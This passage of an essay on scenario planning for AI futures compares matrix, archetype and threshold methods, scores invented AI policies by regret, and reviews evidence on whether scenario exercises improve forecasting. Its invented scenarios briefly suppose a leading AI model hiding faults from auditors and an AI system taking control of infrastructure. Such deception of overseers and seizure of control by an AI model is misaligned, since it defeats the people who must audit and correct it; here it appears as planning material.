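Derbyshire notes that Shell left out probabilities partly so that people would not neglect unlikely but damaging futures. A well-chosen axis helps in the same way. If a team makes automated AI research an axis, two of its four scenarios must take place in a world where it has happened, and the team has to work out who pays taxes and who is in charge there. This is probably the best argument for using a matrix on transformative change, but it depends on the team keeping that end of the axis extreme. Participants who want to agree may soften "AI does nearly all AI research" into "AI is very useful to researchers", which commits them to very little.

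Wright and Goodwin suggest working backwards to prevent this. An organisation writes down its main objectives and the best and worst results it can imagine for each. It then widens each range, asks what could make the new extremes plausible, and repeats this until it can't explain them. A finance ministry that expected growth of between −1% and 4% a year would have to ask what could cause 10%, then 30%. It would also have to write down why it stopped where it did, so that others could challenge its reasons. A 1989 experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people also think of more causes if they imagine that the result has already happened.

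Some events will still have no traceable cause. Wright and Goodwin would list these separately, as crisis managers do, because forcing them into the scenarios would spoil the stories. Derbyshire mentions that in 2014 he and Wright based a new approach to scenario planning on Taleb's work on antifragility, the capacity to gain from shocks. This approach is attractive for AI because a government can ask whether a shock would help or hurt it without first predicting the shock.

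### Four methods applied to the same material

In their 2009 study *Roads Less Travelled*, Andrew Curry and Wendy Schultz tested whether different methods lead people to imagine different futures. A shorter version is reprinted in *CLA 2.0* (Inayatullah and Milojević 2015). The study used material from a Carnegie UK Trust project on the future of civil society in Britain and Ireland up to 2025. Staff from the consultancy The Futures Company and some outside guests worked through this material in two workshops, using two methods in each.

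| Method | Starting point | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-by-two matrix | Top-down or bottom-up institutions; "my identity" or "our identity" | Four scenarios, all national |
| Causal layered analysis | Common claims about civil society and the worldviews behind them | Three scenarios: global, national and local |
| Manoa method | Three emerging issues | One detailed scenario |
| Scenario archetypes | Ready-made outlines of different kinds of future | Five short scenarios |

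In causal layered analysis, participants work down from everyday claims to systems, worldviews and metaphors, then change the worldview and build a scenario from the new one. In the Manoa method, participants work out the consequences of several new developments separately, then ask how those consequences would affect each other.

The matrix produced coherent worlds that were easy to compare, but few new ideas. Participants found the worlds different enough from the present to be useful for strategy, but not startling. Curry and Schultz compare filling in the cells to solving a puzzle. They also warn that the matrix's apparent coverage of the future is "partly an illusion", which can lead people to overlook disruptions from outside the chosen drivers.

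The Manoa scenario was much stranger. The group started with new forms of spirituality, a surveillance state and very long, healthy lives. Older people didn't retire, so younger workers waited longer for promotion and resented it. Constant surveillance made communities safer but led to a backlash, and people would pay a great deal to live outside the system. All three starting developments were in the project's list of drivers, but the matrix group's axes included none of them. This suggests that ranking forces by importance and uncertainty can remove the most transformative ones.

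This is weak evidence against the matrix in general. Each method had one trial, so nobody can separate its effect from that of the group, the time of day or the particular axes. A matrix with very long lives as one axis might have startled people too. The Manoa group completed only three of five steps, and the archetype group ran out of time and skipped the collapse scenario. Curry and Schultz think the short workshops made no material difference to the results, yet they repeatedly blame lack of time for missing depth. Their verdicts rest on their own impressions and those of the participants, and Schultz had developed the Manoa method.

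Even so, Curry and Schultz suggest combining the matrix with other methods rather than abandoning it. For example, scenario writers can ask who is privileged and who is silenced in each world, a question from causal layered analysis.

### Dator's four generic futures

The archetypes in that study descend from work at the University of Hawaii at Manoa, where Jim Dator had tried to make sense of the many conflicting claims people made about the future. Dator (2009), in *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School*, recalls collecting them from company plans, laws, politicians' speeches, science fiction, opinion polls and his own students. He decided that almost all of them belonged in one of four piles:

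- **Continued growth**, the official future of modern governments, in which the economy keeps expanding.
- **Collapse**, from environmental, economic or other causes, which may mean extinction or a simpler way of life.
- **Discipline**, in which society limits growth and organises itself around values such as sustainability or religious belief.
- **Transformation**, in which technology or a change of spirit alters what human life is like.

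Dator places groups directly in one of these futures, usually set 20 to 50 years ahead, and asks them to make the best of it. Each future has good and bad features, so even collapse benefits some people. He insists that the futures rest on different basic ideas about how the world works, and so aren't variations on one set of variables. UNDP uses a similar list of archetypes: baseline, collapse, new equilibrium and transformation.

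Dator's scheme has an advantage for AI futures because it always includes transformation. A matrix includes it only if the team chooses an axis that produces it, and the civil society group didn't. A team that does choose such an axis will cover transformation better than Dator's scheme does, because an axis such as automated AI research would give it two transformed worlds instead of one.

Dator's scheme is also too coarse for many questions about AI. A world where superintelligence cures most diseases and a world where it ignores human wishes could both count as transformation, and the second might also count as collapse. Dator claims that all four futures are equally probable in the long run, but his collection of imagined futures can't support this, because people may imagine some futures often because they make good stories. Giving the four futures equal attention is easier to defend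 as a rule for workshops, where most people otherwise assume that the present will continue.

### Threshold axes

A team can keep the matrix but replace a vague scale with a threshold. For example, it could replace "slow or fast progress" with the question of whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster by 2031, which is close to one of the Centre for Future Generations' definitions. A threshold keeps participants from softening the extreme end and can also serve as a signpost. The team can then check whether the second axis is still meaningful and important on both sides of the threshold.

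A threshold doesn't distinguish between outcomes beyond it, so research that goes three times faster and research that goes a hundred times faster are in the same half of the matrix. The date matters as well, because a government that can't test frontier models until 2031 would be much worse off if agents crossed the threshold in 2028 than in 2030. The government could instead use an axis for whether agents will cross the threshold before the testing institute is ready, which is less elegant but more relevant to its decision.

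### A matrix inside one cell

A second matrix can divide up a world that is too varied for one scenario. For example, the government could write one scenario in which AI research is never automated and four in which it is, by crossing alignment with concentration. The five scenarios would form a tree with a matrix on only one branch, so the alignment of superhuman systems would come up only where it matters.

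If the team instead started with an ordinary matrix and divided one of its cells into four, it would have seven scenarios, and Wack considered even six far too many. The AI institute could study the inner matrix, however, and the transport ministry mostly the outer one. A smaller step is to add emerging issues to each cell and work out their consequences, as a colleague of Curry and Schultz regularly does. This makes the scenarios richer without adding more of them.

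A nested matrix also devotes most of its scenarios to one outcome. In the five-scenario version, four involve automated research, so a reader could easily conclude that automated research has an 80% chance of happening. The government would have to explain that it split this outcome into four scenarios because its policies would differ between them, and that the number of scenarios doesn't indicate probability.

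### Separate scenarios for AI and society

Virmajoki and Laakkonen propose writing two sets of scenarios, one for how AI develops and one for the setting in which people use it. The setting can be anything from the whole world to a small team. Planners then "inject" an AI scenario into each setting and work out what happens.

Their example is AI that groups research papers by subject and suggests links between distant fields. It might lead to new collaborations in a university that is already breaking down barriers between departments, but even an excellent system would achieve little where departments resist change. The method makes it harder for planners to assume that a technology has the same effects everywhere, and it lets them change the date of the injection, as in the atomic bomb example. Three AI scenarios, four settings and two dates would give 24 combinations, so planners would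 still have to choose which to write up.

Social and AI scenarios are hardest to keep separate when the AI is most powerful. Virmajoki and Laakkonen place AGI more than 15 years ahead, but it could arrive much sooner, as in Take-Off. An AI system that could do most jobs would change the social scenario as soon as planners injected it. They would have to rewrite that scenario, ask how the changed society would treat AI, and then revise the AI scenario. For example, if the government injected Take-Off into a stable, prosperous country in 2029, its description of that country's courts and hospitals would hold only until the AI system took control of the infrastructure they depend on.

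## How do the four worlds inform decisions?

Planners work out how a policy they are considering would perform in each of the four worlds, then revise the policy, combine it with others or drop it.

### Testing a policy in each world

The invented government built its four worlds by crossing alignment with the concentration of frontier development. Suppose it is now choosing between three policies, which are also invented:

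- **Back one national leader.** The government puts most of its AI budget into one domestic company, which will supply the country's public services.
- **License frontier development.** Any developer that wants to train or sell a frontier model in the country needs a licence, and must give the testing institute full access to the model.
- **Open access with stronger defences.** Anyone may use and modify any model, and the government spends its budget on protection against cyberattacks, automated fraud and other misuse.

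A policy has to be specific enough to fail. "Promote safe AI" would pass in every world, because nobody could say what it required.

Licensing does fairly well in most of the worlds. In Sequoia, the institute mostly repeats tests that three careful companies have already run, but the government can use licence conditions to limit sudden price rises. In Birch, the institute must handle more than twenty developers and delays some useful products, but it also hinders criminals. Licensing is most valuable in Banyan, because the institute has only three companies to inspect and auditors might find the hidden faults before 2033. In Hazel, people keep using unlicensed copies that run abroad.

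The national leader is a great success in Sequoia if it becomes one of the three companies, because the country then no longer depends on foreign suppliers. In Birch it is an expensive way to get what twenty other developers sell. In Banyan it leaves the government as the main investor in an unreliable system and its biggest customer. Open access suits Birch, where small firms benefit from cheap models and the police can cope with the fraud. It does little good in Banyan, where the danger comes from a model the ministries chose to buy.

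The team scores each policy from 0 to 10 in each world, then calculates the policy's regret, which is the gap between its score and the best score in that world. The table shows regret in brackets.

| Policy | Sequoia (holds, concentrated) | Birch (holds, dispersed) | Banyan (fails, concentrated) | Hazel (fails, dispersed) | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back one national leader | 9 (0) | 4 (5) | 1 (5) | 2 (3) | 5 |
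| License frontier development | 6 (3) | 6 (3) | 6 (0) | 4 (1) | **3** |
| Open access, stronger defences | 4 (5) | 9 (0) | 2 (4) | 5 (0) | 5 |

A government that wants to minimize its maximum regret would choose licensing, even though licensing is the best policy only in Banyan. This rule suits planners who have no probabilities for their worlds. Having probabilities could change the choice. For example, if the three worlds other than Sequoia were equally likely, the national leader would have the highest expected score once Sequoia was more than 50% likely.

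### A world the team left out

In all four worlds, developers keep producing better models, though slowly in Sequoia and Hazel. If progress instead stalls in 2028, cheap models of similar quality are soon available everywhere and criminals' tools stop improving, so open access with stronger defences scores 9. The national leader scores 5, because it has time to catch up with its rivals but sells an ordinary product. Licensing scores 3, because the institute has few new models to test and its rules still hold back small firms.

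| Policy | Score if progress stalls | Regret if progress stalls | Maximum regret, four worlds | Maximum regret, five worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back one national leader | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| License frontier development | 3 | 6 | 3 | **6** |
| Open access, stronger defences | 9 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Licensing goes from best to worst, although the policy itself hasn't changed. A policy is robust only across the worlds a team includes, and teams do leave this one out. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* largely assumes that AI investment and progress will continue. It acknowledges that a long stagnation would substantially change the strategic picture, but doesn't develop that scenario in detail.

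Maximum regret doesn't account for probability, so licensing would rank last on it even if a stall had only a 1% chance. The government therefore shouldn't necessarily abandon licensing. If the other four worlds were equally likely, open access would have a higher expected score than licensing only if the chance of a stall exceeded about 8%.

Maximum regret also depends on which policies are on the list, so a policy that the government might never adopt can change which of the other two looks better. With open access on the list, maximum regret over the five worlds is 5 for the national leader and 6 for licensing, so the national leader looks better. If the government ruled out open access, licensing's maximum regret would fall to 3 while the national leader's stayed at 5, and licensing would look better.

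The scores may be biased. According to RAND's review, the harm from too little preparation is more vivid and easier to attribute than the harm from too much regulation, which is diffuse because nobody can count the innovations that people never pursued. A team could therefore easily score licensing too generously in Birch.

Redesigning the policy is probably the most useful response to the fifth world. Suppose the government adds a clause that suspends licensing if no stronger model appears for two years. The clause raises licensing's score in the stalled world from 3 to 5. It might lower the score in Hazel from 4 to 3, because progress is slow there too and the clause could take effect when people still need protection. Licensing's maximum regret over the five worlds is then 4, the lowest of the three.

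### Robust options, hedges and actions that wait

A robust option performs acceptably in every scenario considered. If the government treats a score of 4 as acceptable, licensing in its original form is robust across the four worlds, but none of the three policies is robust across all five.

A hedge costs something in most worlds but limits the damage in one. In Banyan, the ministries rejected a backup supplier because it would have doubled the cost. A cheaper hedge would be to keep enough trained staff to run the most important services by hand for a month. This would waste money in Sequoia, where the staff would never need to do so.

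Other actions make sense only if a signpost appears. The government had already decided that fewer than five frontier developers by 2029 would point to Sequoia or Banyan. It could respond to that count with price controls on public contracts, which would be pointless in Birch. If a law takes 18 months to pass and the signpost appears only 12 months before the law is needed, a government that waits for the signpost to start will be six months late. It should draft the law now, which takes few resources, and leave only the vote until the signpost appears.

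Waiting for a signpost doesn't work when it comes too late or not at all. In Banyan, the government already depends on the model by the time auditors find its hidden faults, so the government needs a hedge.

### The Forum's "no-regret" strategies

The World Economic Forum ends its paper on jobs with nine strategies that it calls potential "no-regret" moves for businesses. Strictly, a policy has no regret only if it is the best available in every world, which is very rare. The Forum uses the term more loosely, for strategies that could help a business prepare for any of its four scenarios, and doesn't score them against alternatives.

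One way to judge such advice is to ask whether a competent manager might reasonably do the opposite. Several of the nine fail this test. Nobody would advise a company against aligning its technology and talent strategies, looking after its data, forming useful partnerships, anticipating talent needs, building trust, or preparing for effects that differ between occupations and markets. All of this advice could have appeared in a management book from before the current AI boom.

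The more specific strategies are easier to regret. The Forum recommends investing in collaboration between people and AI and in "agentic workflows", in which AI systems carry out several steps of a task on their own. But in the Age of Displacement, few opportunities remain by 2030 for people and AI to complement each other. In Stalled Progress, networks of agents take off only at a few leading companies, and one of the top risks is overinvesting in AI. "Start small, build fast, scale what works" is sensible when progress is slow, but in Supercharged Progress a company that spent two years on low-risk experiments might lose to bolder rivals. The advice that older workers should learn about AI from younger colleagues is also specific, but its value depends little on which world arrives.

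The scenario-specific advice is more useful because it contains real choices. In Supercharged Progress, the Forum tells companies to redesign their business models around networks of agents. In Stalled Progress, it tells them to strengthen their financial buffers and concentrate on core markets. Both cost money, so a company has to decide how much to put into each. For the Age of Displacement, the Forum suggests using several AI providers so that companies don't depend on one. That would be a good hedge in the other worlds too, and a company could test it by timing a switch between providers.

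The World Economic Forum's previous matrix, in *Scenarios for the Global Economy*, crossed geopolitical volatility with the pace of technology adoption. The Forum says that paper also offered "no-regret" strategies, so these strategies may reflect the format of the series more than any particular set of worlds.

### Do the Forum's indicators separate its worlds?

The Forum also lists eight indicators, seven with a baseline value, and uses arrows to show how each might move in each scenario by 2030. It describes the directions as illustrative. The last column below shows which worlds each indicator could be used to distinguish, based on a comparison of the scenario narratives.

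| Indicator | Baseline | What it could separate |
|---|---|---|
| Average score of the top five models on MMMU, a test that combines text and images | 84.2 | Very little, since the maximum is 100 |
| AI literacy | None | Nothing until someone measures it |
| Labour productivity growth | 1.5% a year | Stalled Progress from the other three |
| Unemployment | 5% | The Age of Displacement from the other three |
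| Consumer confidence index | 48.8 | Co-Pilot Economy (rises) from the Age of Displacement and Stalled Progress (falls) |
| Businesses scaling AI agents | 23% | Stalled Progress from the two exponential worlds |
| Hourly earnings of the top tenth compared with the bottom tenth | 16.8 times | Very little, since inequality widens in all four |
| Operating margin of S&P 500 companies | 12.6% | Stalled Progress (falls) from the other three (rises) |

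The figure of 23% for AI agents comes from a 2025 survey by McKinsey, which repeated the survey in May and June 2026. As Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, report, 40% of respondents at organisations with annual revenue of at least $1 billion now say they are scaling agents in one or more business functions, up from 27%. At smaller organisations the share stayed at about 22%. They don't give a combined figure, but weighting the two groups by their number of respondents gives about 29%. The same calculation for 2025 gives about 24%, close to the published 23%. (Another finding, that about two in ten are scaling agents across the whole organisation, answers a narrower question and doesn't mean that use has fallen.)

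A rise from 23% to about 29% isn't enough to determine which of the four worlds is emerging. Use of agents grows quickly in both exponential worlds and could grow moderately in the Co-Pilot Economy. The gap between large and small organisations looks a little like Stalled Progress, where only a few companies gain much, but large organisations often adopt technology first. More importantly, the indicator hardly measures workforce readiness. Companies might use agents because their staff know how to work with them, or because they can't find staff.

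Suppose a team thinks the four worlds are equally likely. It also thinks the share of large organisations scaling agents could pass 50% next year, with a 90% chance in each exponential world, 60% in the Co-Pilot Economy and 30% in Stalled Progress. If the share does pass 50%, the probabilities become 33% for each exponential world, 22% for the Co-Pilot Economy and 11% for Stalled Progress. The team would have evidence that AI progress is exponential, but Supercharged Progress and the Age of Displacement would still be equally likely.

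Other results from the same survey also fit different worlds. Eight in ten respondents say AI has made them more productive, which suits the Co-Pilot Economy. But the share who attribute any of their organisation's operating profit to AI is still 37%, which looks more like Stalled Progress. There is little sign of the Age of Displacement yet, as only 14% of respondents at organisations using AI report that it helped shrink the workforce over the past year. The share expecting such a reduction in the coming year has risen from 32% in 2025 to 39%, but managers' expectations are a poor signpost because last year's were too high.

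A company would do better to watch several indicators together. High productivity growth would suggest Supercharged Progress or the Co-Pilot Economy if unemployment is steady, and the Age of Displacement if unemployment is rising. But unemployment rises only after people lose their jobs, which is late for a company or government that wanted to retrain them.

### Forecasts, triggers and conditional questions

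RAND's review is about what decision makers should do with forecasts of AGI, defined mainly as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models drafted most of the review, and four researchers directed, checked and revised the work.

The forecasts vary widely. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. The median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Some leaders of AI companies expect AGI within one to four years. The review advises planners to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of choosing one date and optimising for it. Defence planners similarly prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is. The invented government could write one world in which AGI arrives before its testing institute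 is ready and another in which it arrives fifteen years later, then see which plans depend on the date.

The review recommends some investments regardless of when AGI arrives, such as technical expertise, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and forums for international coordination. Other policies depend on timing. Policymakers who impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming that AGI is close, while those who wait to see how workers are affected are assuming that there is time to respond. The second assumption is risky because retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance can take years to set up.

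Planners should also decide in advance what would make them reconsider. The review's two examples are AI systems that complete weeks-long software projects on their own and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. Either would call for revising plans that assume AGI is a long way off.

But the review also warns against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and beaten many difficult tests without any sudden change in policy, partly because people disagreed about what the results meant. On this view, a trigger should start a policy review and leave the response open. That seems right for a drastic measure such as a ban, but officials could hold the policy review and then do nothing. A reasonable compromise would be a default response that takes effect after 90 days unless a minister publishes reasons for stopping it.

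The triggers also need reliable measurements. According to the review, leading AI tests often stop being useful within two years because models reach the top scores. AI companies can best measure how much of their research is automated, but they may not want to share the answer, so a government could miss the second trigger.

A forecast that an event has a 20% chance doesn't show whether a policy would make it more or less likely. The review therefore recommends conditional questions, which ask how the forecast would change under different policies. For example, the government could ask how likely its auditors would be, with and without licensing, to find a hidden fault within six months if three companies trained every frontier model. If forecasters said 60% with licensing and 20% without it, the government would have a better basis for scoring licensing in Banyan. It would have to word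 the question carefully, because countries that adopt licensing may differ in other ways, such as having better auditors, and forecasters could mistake those differences for an effect of the licences.

### Policy advice for eight worlds

Sullivan and Feldman want American policymakers to choose the world they think most likely as a base case and test each major proposal against it. Policymakers should then look for ways to avoid the worst outcomes in the most dangerous worlds, even if those worlds are less likely, and ask which policies they could reverse if the base case turned out to be wrong.

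The table compares their advice for the four worlds in which China is racing to the frontier.

| | Public investment | Controls on chip exports | Access to American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| **World One: superintelligence, hard to catch up** | Consider a new Manhattan Project | Tighten as far as enforcement allows | Guard them against theft |
| **World Three: superintelligence, easy to catch up** | Keep research spending high and match each advance with new defences | Useless if China has its own chips, otherwise a way to buy time | Work with allies and China to keep the technology from rogue states and other dangerous groups |
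| **World Five: bounded AI, hard to catch up** | Fund research and long-term industrial policy, but not at emergency levels | Keep them without hindering deployment abroad | Spread American and allied systems abroad quickly |
| **World Seven: bounded AI, easy to catch up** | Innovate at least as fast as China | Little benefit, and possibly harmful | Open or widely license safe versions |

This is more useful than a list of "no-regret" strategies because it shows which policies conflict. Sullivan and Feldman name priorities that hold in most of their worlds, including computing power, energy, basic research, talent and alliances, but these are nearly as general as the Forum's nine strategies. The harder choices are in the table, where the best policy on chips or open models in one world could be a serious mistake in another.

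Officials may treat the base case as a forecast, though. A government that considered Sequoia most likely would begin with the national leader and might pay too little attention to the national leader's score of 1 in Banyan. Sullivan and Feldman try to prevent this by asking for a plan ready to execute in all eight worlds and having the National Security Council test American policy against them. Intelligence agencies would track the pace of progress, how quickly others copy new capabilities, and Chinese investment, then update the odds of each world. The article gives no thresholds for these signals, so two agencies could recommend different plans from the same evidence.

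Asking which policies are reversible is especially helpful when nobody knows which world is coming. If Washington released its best models because it expected World Seven and then found itself in World One, it couldn't recall them, and a rival racing for superintelligence would have copies. If it made the opposite mistake, it would lose customers abroad but could still release the models later. Until the signals clearly favour World Seven, it makes sense to release weaker models and keep the strongest ones closed. Export controls are harder to judge. Washington can lift them in a day, but by then they may have encouraged China to build a chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers.

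## Do scenario exercises improve judgement?

Scenario exercises often change what people think, but few researchers have tested whether people judge better afterwards. Most experiments measured confidence, choices or participants' opinions of their own decisions, which are easier to measure than accuracy. The psychologist Philip Tetlock measured accuracy and found that imagining more scenarios could reduce it. In a later forecasting tournament, a short course in scenario thinking made forecasts slightly more accurate.

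### Experiments with students

*Multiple Scenario Development* (Schoemaker, 1993) reports two experiments on how scenarios affect the ranges people put around their estimates. According to Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts’ Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, the participants were MBA students who made forecasts about a business issue they chose, such as a company's profit margin or market share. After working with scenarios they gave wider ranges, so they had become less confident.

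Wider ranges are an improvement only if the original ones were too narrow. If a student's ranges are meant to contain the right answer 90% of the time but do so only 60% of the time, widening them should help. If they already contain it 90% of the time, widening them just makes them less informative. Schoemaker also had no control group, so the students may have become less confident simply because they had thought about the question for longer.

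Kuhn and Sniezek did use a control group in 1996 and got the opposite result. They asked psychology undergraduates for long-range forecasts, such as the world's population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who had read one or more scenarios were more confident than those who had read none. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because of the control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their topics.

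Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, studied framing bias, the tendency to choose differently depending on how an option is worded. For example, people may prefer a plan that "saves 200 of 600 jobs" to one that "loses 400 of 600 jobs". In an experiment with 252 graduate management students, scenario planning reduced this bias and improved the students' ratings of their own decisions more than traditional planning tools did. But people who have just finished an elaborate exercise may feel that they decided well whether or not they did.

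In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, players ran a simulated business whose successful strategy stopped working. Considering several scenarios helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in a new strategy, although the effect depended on how well they had been doing before. The game required a change of strategy, but a real company doing the same exercise might abandon a strategy that still works.

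All of these are experiments on scenario planning in general. None of them compared a two-by-two matrix with another way of making scenarios.

### Experts and a real matrix

Phadnis and colleagues came closer to testing the matrix. They used four scenarios about American freight transport that their project had produced by crossing two axes. In three one-day workshops, executives and government planners considered which roads, railways and ports an agency should invest in over the next 30 years. The agencies had invited the participants for their knowledge of the region and intended to use their advice.

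Before the workshop, each expert recommended for or against every investment and said how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert to one scenario at random, keeping a similar mix of organisations in each group. The groups watched a video about their scenario and discussed it. Each member divided 100 points among the investments that would be most useful in that world and vetoed up to three that would be a waste of money. The experts then answered the original questions again. After lunch, they saw the other groups' scenarios and conclusions and answered a third time.

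At the second workshop, held at a port, the experts' average confidence was 81.1% at the start of the process and 81.4% at the end. Yet in about 70% of their judgements, they had changed either the recommendation or their confidence in it. At the first workshop they changed 55%, and the share of judgements in favour of an investment fell from 80% to 73%.

The direction of the changes depended on the scenario. When experts at the port changed their minds about an investment their group had found useful, 63% of the changes were in its favour, compared with 47% for all investments. When the group had found an investment wasteful, 69% of the changes were against it, compared with 53% overall.

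This is hard to call an improvement. Each expert read a randomly assigned scenario, so reading it gave them no reason to think that world was more likely than the others. Two planners with the same knowledge could have formed different opinions of the same railway just because they had read different scenarios. Phadnis and colleagues think the scenarios may have helped the experts find new reasons for or against an investment. That may well be true, but someone who reads only one scenario finds reasons that apply in that world. The invented government should therefore be careful about sending its transport ministry only the Sequoia story.

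At the port, experts revised 37% of the judgements they had been certain about and 76% of the others. Some of the certain judgements may have been right, or the experts may have read a scenario that matched what they already expected. But if scenario planning is supposed to correct overconfidence, it had the least effect where overconfidence was most likely.

In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose among four ways of investing, from committing money to specific projects to setting aside a fund for a whole type of infrastructure. After they saw several scenarios, support for the least flexible option fell from 65% to 50%, while support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%. This may be the most encouraging result, because a flexible plan is easier to correct. However, the experts may have realised which answer the exercise favoured, because the questionnaire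 identified the more flexible options and the workshop included a discussion of which investments were useful in most scenarios and which in only some.

None of the workshops had a control group, so nobody can separate the effect of the scenarios from the effect of a day's conversation with other experts. Some answers would also have changed if people had filled in the same questionnaire twice without a workshop in between. It will take decades to find out whether the experts' later recommendations were better than their earlier ones.

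Studies of company performance don't establish whether scenario exercises improve judgement either. Phadnis and colleagues mention one that linked scenario planning with faster growth and higher profits, but strong companies may be more likely to pay for scenario planning.

### Tetlock's experiments

For his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected experts' predictions about politics and economics for almost 20 years and checked them against events. Experts he called foxes, who drew on many ideas and changed their minds readily, predicted better than hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything (Collins, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*).

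Tetlock also gave some of his experts a scenario exercise. One version, at around the time of a referendum on independence for Quebec, was about whether Canada would break up. When he asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to about 100%. He then divided the possible outcomes into more detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of hostility. Only one of these could happen, so the total should still have been 100%, but it averaged 158%, and 209% for the foxes.

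The economist Bryan Caplan discusses the mechanism in *Mind Wide Open*, published on Bet On It. An expert who pictures Quebec leaving Canada, and then Alberta considering its options, has a vivid and believable story in mind. As Tetlock puts it, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus". The expert judges each story more or less on its own, and doesn't lower the probabilities of the others enough to make room for it.

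Rescaling the probabilities to add up to 100% doesn't fix the problem. In an invented example, a forecaster first gives Canada a 10% chance of breaking up and a 90% chance of staying together. She then considers four ways it could break up and gives each a 12% chance, for a total of 48%. Her probabilities for the different ways it could stay together total 110%. Dividing everything by the combined total of 158% makes her probabilities consistent, but the chance of a break-up is now 30%, three times her first estimate, because a small probability has more room to rise than a large one.

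Something like this seems to have happened to the foxes. Collins reports that after they adjusted their probabilities to add up to 100%, they were no more accurate than the hedgehogs. According to Caplan, the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. Hedgehogs did better, he says, because they dismissed the stranger stories. This is awkward for scenario planners, since open-minded specialists are the people they would want in a workshop.

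The result depends partly on the cases Tetlock chose. Canada stayed together, so anyone the exercise persuaded to take a break-up more seriously became less accurate. If he had run the exercise on the Soviet Union in 1988, the same shift might have scored as more accurate. But most dramatic possibilities don't happen, so an exercise that makes all of them seem likelier will usually reduce accuracy unless people were underestimating them to begin with.

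Tetlock's exercise also had more branches than a two-by-two matrix, and he asked for a probability for each one, which planners in the intuitive-logics tradition normally don't do. A planner could fairly object that the exercise tested arithmetic that planners avoid. But leaving out the numbers doesn't stop a vivid story from seeming more likely than it is, and it makes the error harder to see.

### The conjunction fallacy

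The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking that several things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Compare two claims about the invented country:

- By the end of 2033, auditors discover that a leading AI model has been hiding faults.
- Smaller AI developers run out of money, ministries sign long contracts with the survivors, and by the end of 2033 auditors discover that a leading AI model has been hiding faults.

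The second claim can't be more likely than the first, because the first is true whenever the second is. But the second may seem more likely because it explains how the situation came about.

The full story of Banyan has five steps: the smaller developers fail, the ministries sign contracts, a model starts to hide faults, the auditors notice, and the companies agree to stop training. If each step has an 80% chance once the previous ones have happened, the whole story has a chance of about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). But a reader who finds every step convincing may think it is quite likely.

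The 33% applies only to that exact story. The Banyan cell also includes worlds in which three companies dominate and alignment fails but the ministries never sign the contracts, so the cell must be at least as likely as the story. Treating the story as the whole cell leads to a second mistake, common in arguments about AI risk. Somebody describes one way that AI could cause a disaster, and a critic finds a weak step and concludes that disasters of that kind won't happen, even though the critic has refuted only one story in the cell.

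Schoemaker thinks scenarios may help because one bias partly offsets another. An overconfident manager believes too strongly in one future, and detailed stories make the others seem more likely than they are. This would explain why the same exercise could help a manager who had only one plan and harm someone who had already considered several possibilities. If so, a planner would need to know how overconfident the participants were before deciding how vivid to make the scenarios.

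### Teaching people to use scenarios

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, tested scenario training against a control group. In 2011, an American intelligence research agency began a forecasting tournament on world events. Tetlock's team randomly assigned its forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes.

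The scenario course taught people to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. It also warned them about incoherent stories and about probabilities that add up to more than 100%. The probability course taught them to look at how often similar events had happened, to average several estimates, and to avoid common errors such as overconfidence.

The researchers used Brier scores, which measure the distance between a forecast and what happened, from 0 (best) to 2 (worst). If somebody gives an event a 10% chance and it doesn't happen, the score is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. At 30% it would be 0.18, so the forecaster who changed her mind about Canada would have scored worse. The table shows average scores by when people made their forecasts, for questions open for at least a month.

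| | No training | Scenario training | Probability training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Working alone, first week** | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| **Working alone, middle two weeks** | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| **Working alone, last week** | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| **In a team, first week** | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| **In a team, middle two weeks** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| **In a team, last week** | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.19 |

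Overall, scenario training was better than no training but worse than probability training. Its benefit over no training was clearest in the first week, when the teams had the least news available. By the middle of the period the benefit had disappeared, and in the last week teams with scenario training did slightly worse than teams with no training.

This result is more favourable to scenarios than Tetlock's earlier experiment, perhaps because the course warned people about the error the foxes had made. The benefit was small, though, and the questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days. The forecasters were also learning to think up their own scenarios, which is different from reading four that someone else wrote about the 2030s.

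### Should scenarios have probabilities?

Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe two opposing views. Scenario planners think there are so many possible futures that people can only judge how plausible each one is. Forecasters think people can estimate the odds.

The planners have a good case for leaving out probabilities when events are rare and have large effects. In *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events*, Wright finds fundamental weaknesses in every existing method of forecasting such events, including expert judgement, statistical models and prediction markets. Attaching a probability to a guess about superintelligence could therefore make it seem more reliable than it is. The Centre for Future Generations declined to give likelihoods for its five AI scenarios. But Wright concludes that scenario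 planning is also a problematic way to anticipate rare events, so leaving out the probabilities doesn't solve the problem.

The forecasters can reply that readers will supply their own probabilities. If a report gives four worlds the same number of pages, one official may assume that each has a 25% chance, while another privately dismisses three as science fiction. Both can agree that all four are "plausible" and then argue about the budget without understanding why they disagree. If each had written down their probabilities, they could at least have compared their reasons.

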